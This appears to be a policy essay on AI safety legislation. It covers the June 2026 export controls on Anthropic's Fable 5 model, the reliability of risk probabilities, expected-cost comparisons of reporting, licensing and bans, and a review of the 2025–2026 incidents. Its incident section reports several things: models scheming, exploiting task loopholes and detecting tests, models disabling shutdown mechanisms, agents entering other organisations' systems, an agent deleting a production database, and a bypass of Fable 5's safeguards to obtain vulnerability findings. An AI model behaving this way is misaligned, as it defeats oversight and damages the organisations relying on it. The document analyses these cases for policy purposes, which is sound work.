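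Sanders and Casar say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to halt development if their models outpaced their safeguards, and have taken no meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is a little unfair, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, though both were also said to be working on more powerful ones. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever its rivals start catching up.

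Some critics distrust these warnings because they come from the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies respond to the threat of regulation by flooding the debate with potential future risks. If so, legislators should discount what executives say about the danger. The argument about spending would still hold, because a company that exaggerates a risk still has little reason to pay for reducing it.

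### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

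According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders have little to compare it with because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

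Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the directive's legal basis was most likely a 2018 export law. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict chip exports to particular buyers, but it had never used one this broadly.

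The order also took away a security tool that people were using for defence. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. A French presidential candidate warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". Hendrix reports that cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter urging the administration to reverse course.

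The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company had agreed to work with the government on future releases, and the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the department had "strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety protocols".

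Lieu uses the episode to argue for his AI Kill Switch Act, because officials had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. But his bill would not have authorised a milder order in this case, since its covered incidents do not include finding a way around a model's safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have had to find in writing that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been difficult if older models could do the same things. Either bill might therefore have protected Anthropic if officials had used it instead of export law.

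The controls are good evidence that officials need a procedure in place before a crisis, with published reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal, but poor evidence for any particular definition of danger. A defender of improvisation could point out that the models were available again within three weeks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins reply that this was an easy case, because defenders may need only a few weeks to repair software. Defences against a biological threat, such as vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, take much longer to prepare.

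### Probabilities that nobody can check

Opponents of early laws object that supporters can't show how likely a catastrophe is. According to *Section by Section*, the findings in the bill to stop new AI data centres include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that legislators should not rely on such estimates.

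An unreliable probability is most misleading when someone multiplies it by an enormous loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which could justify a very expensive law. But someone else could claim a one-in-a-million chance that the law would stop AI from preventing a deadly pandemic, and the same calculation would count against the law. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that people cannot even list all the harms that frontier AI might cause, let alone assign a probability to each.

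Law professor Matthew Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) argues that governments already regulate risks from pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without knowing exact probabilities. Tokson also thinks experts can estimate the risk from AI by breaking it into parts and looking for precedents for each. With invented numbers, for example, a 50 percent chance of superhuman AI, a 40 percent chance that it has the wrong goals and a 50 percent chance that it then destroys humanity multiply to a 10 percent risk. Separate estimates make it easier to see where people disagree, but small differences in each estimate compound, and a sceptic who halves each number gets 1.25 percent.

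Tokson recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He limits it to catastrophic risks whose likelihood is more than trivial, so legislators still need at least a rough probability. Maximin also doesn't clearly favor or oppose a national ban, because with or without one, the worst case may be that a developer somewhere loses control of a superintelligence.

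### Early rules and missed opportunities

Bommasani and colleagues take a middle position in a report that Governor Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047. They neither support nor oppose any particular bill. They describe an "evidence dilemma," a term from an international scientific assessment. Early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared. They propose laws that produce evidence, including laws on public disclosure, independent evaluation, harm reporting and whistleblower protection.

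Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that only harm that has already occurred counts as evidence. They write that nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. The example is less helpful for AI, because physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do, while nobody has a comparable theory of when people would lose control of AI. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

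Two historical cases show that both waiting and acting early can do lasting harm. In 1988, a student's computer worm infected 5–10 percent of all machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had known for years about the weaknesses it exploited, but policymakers responded to individual incidents, and the insecure design became too entrenched to replace. The first American cigarette warning, required from 1966, came early but was a single mild line that tobacco companies had lobbied for. Weak federal rules later overrode stronger state ones.

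An early AI law could likewise entrench a focus on the wrong threat. The alarm of spring 2026 was about hacking, so a law passed then might have focused on public releases of models that are good at hacking. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that some of the most serious risks may instead come from models that companies use internally. Restrictions can also cause new problems. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that limiting access to powerful models leaves control of AI with a few companies.

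### What delay costs

Bostrom's objection to a ban is that people are already dying. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when:

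(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 percent.

The calculation also counts only people alive today, so it gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. The mathematician Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, delaying launch is often better if the initial risk is high and safety improves over time. The delay is usually less than ten years, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

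His argument therefore counts most against a permanent ban. It counts somewhat against licensing, which could delay useful models, and hardly at all against a reporting rule, which would not delay them.

### A worked example

An expected-cost calculation can show how much of the disagreement depends on the probability of disaster. All the figures here are invented. Suppose a disaster in the next ten years would cost $10 trillion. A measure is worth having if its expected benefit exceeds its cost, where:

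expected benefit = probability of disaster × share of the risk prevented × cost of disaster

| Measure | Cost over ten years | Share of risk prevented | Benefit at 2% probability | Benefit at 20% | Benefit at 90% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $0.1 billion | 2% | $4 billion | $40 billion | $180 billion | 0.05% |
| Licensing | $50 billion | 20% | $40 billion | $400 billion | $1,800 billion | 2.5% |
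| Ban | $2,000 billion | 60% | $120 billion | $1,200 billion | $5,400 billion | 33% |

The three probabilities come from the range of expert opinion that Soares describes. At 2 percent, only the reporting rule is worth its cost. At 20 percent, licensing is also worth its cost, and at 90 percent all three are. A ban that is worth its cost may still be a worse choice than licensing, which prevents a third as much harm at a fortieth of the cost. In this example, the ban is better than licensing only if the probability is above about 49 percent.

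The value of the ban depends as much on the share of the risk it prevents as on the probability of disaster. If developers moved abroad and the ban prevented only 15 percent of the risk, its benefit would be at most $1,500 billion even if disaster were certain, which is less than the ban would cost.

The size of the loss also matters, and $10 trillion is less than a tenth of annual world output. If the loss were $100 trillion, the ban would break even at about 3 percent. Because people don't agree on a price for human extinction, a calculation like this can show which assumptions a law depends on, but not whether to pass it.

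The case for acting early is stronger when the harm is irreversible. Spread evenly over time, the licensing rule's cost is $5 billion a year, and a 10 percent risk over ten years is roughly 1 percent a year. The expected benefit of having the rule in place this year is then $20 billion. If people could recover 90 percent of what they lost in the disaster, the benefit would fall to $2 billion, less than the rule's annual cost, and it would make sense to wait. Waiting also has less value when a disaster is permanent, because Congress could not use what it learned from a disaster that left nobody in control, whereas it can repeal a law that proves unnecessary.

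Laws can also cause irreversible harm. If a patient dies because a licensing office delayed a medical AI model, repealing the licensing law later does not undo the death.

### What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Researchers have good evidence that AI systems sometimes deceive people and cheat. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that models from many companies had shown signs of scheming, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims during training but later pursues different ones. They also reported that models had exploited loopholes in their tasks and could often tell when they were being tested. They called the effects "currently benign" and cautioned that tests often differ from real use.

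Evidence on shutdown resistance comes mostly from experiments. In 2025, Palisade Research found that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of simple tasks. The rate depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions, which suggests that some models were prioritizing the task and had no general tendency to preserve themselves.

By the summer of 2026, the effects were also occurring outside tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models got into other organisations' systems. Lieu describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a login problem. The sponsors of three state laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

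A catastrophe would require an AI system that breaks its rules, can do enormous damage, and cannot be stopped in time. The incidents are strong evidence that systems break rules and some evidence that they are becoming more capable. They are not evidence that people would be unable to regain control, because people regained it in every known case. Sherman's office cites research on models "plotting to murder", but forming such a plan in a researcher's scenario does not show that a model could carry it out.

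The absence of a catastrophe so far is not very reassuring either. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, four years ago. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 10 percent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one would have been 66 percent. The models of those years were also weaker than the ones companies are building now.

### Matching the measure to the evidence

The evidence is strong enough for some measures and too weak for others, because each depends on different facts.

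| Measure | What supporters need to show | State of the evidence | Cost if the danger proves small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | The danger is plausible and companies neglect it | Good | A modest amount of public money |
| Reporting | Serious misbehaviour happens and outsiders learn of it late | Good | Staff time |
| Shutdown capability | A company may need to stop a model quickly | Good | Engineering work |
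| Licensing | Officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones, and do so promptly | Partial | Delayed products and fewer competitors |
| Ban | Catastrophe is likely, milder measures would fail, and other countries would comply | Weak and disputed | Large benefits lost, perhaps for good |

Research funding needs less justification than other measures because little money is lost if it proves unnecessary. Under the worked example's assumptions and a 1 percent chance of disaster, a $5 million research programme would pay for itself if it removed one part in 20,000 of that risk. Many other programmes could pass the same test, so Congress would still have to compare them. Research that found no danger would still provide useful evidence.

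A reporting rule also helps Congress decide what to do next. If reports showed that agents were getting around controls less often each year, the case for licensing would weaken. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would collect similar information about automated research. The office of Rep. George Whitesides says the government has no reliable way to track how quickly companies' internal capabilities are growing.

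Requiring companies to be able to shut down their models is easier to justify than letting officials order a shutdown. Meeting the requirement takes engineering work, while a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. Lieu compares his bill to the government's powers to recall contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. The comparison supports a power to act against a particular system after something has gone wrong, but gives little support to a ban on a whole category of systems.

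Licensing requires reliable tests as well as evidence of danger. A dangerous model can look safe if it recognises that it is being tested, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins say that neither the government nor outside testers are ready to evaluate models at scale before release. A licensing law passed today might therefore delay safe models without reliably stopping dangerous ones. Congress could reduce this problem by funding testers before requiring licences.

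A ban could become easier to justify if people failed for weeks to remove an escaped system, or if governments agreed on a way to verify that nobody was secretly building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the decisive evidence might come with the catastrophe. Building the tools for a slowdown without using them yet would partly address this concern, and it appeals to some opponents of stricter laws. Dean Ball, who had attacked the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as a veto point, signed "Pacing the Frontier" and wrote that he did not know whether slowing AI development would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it "would be negligent".
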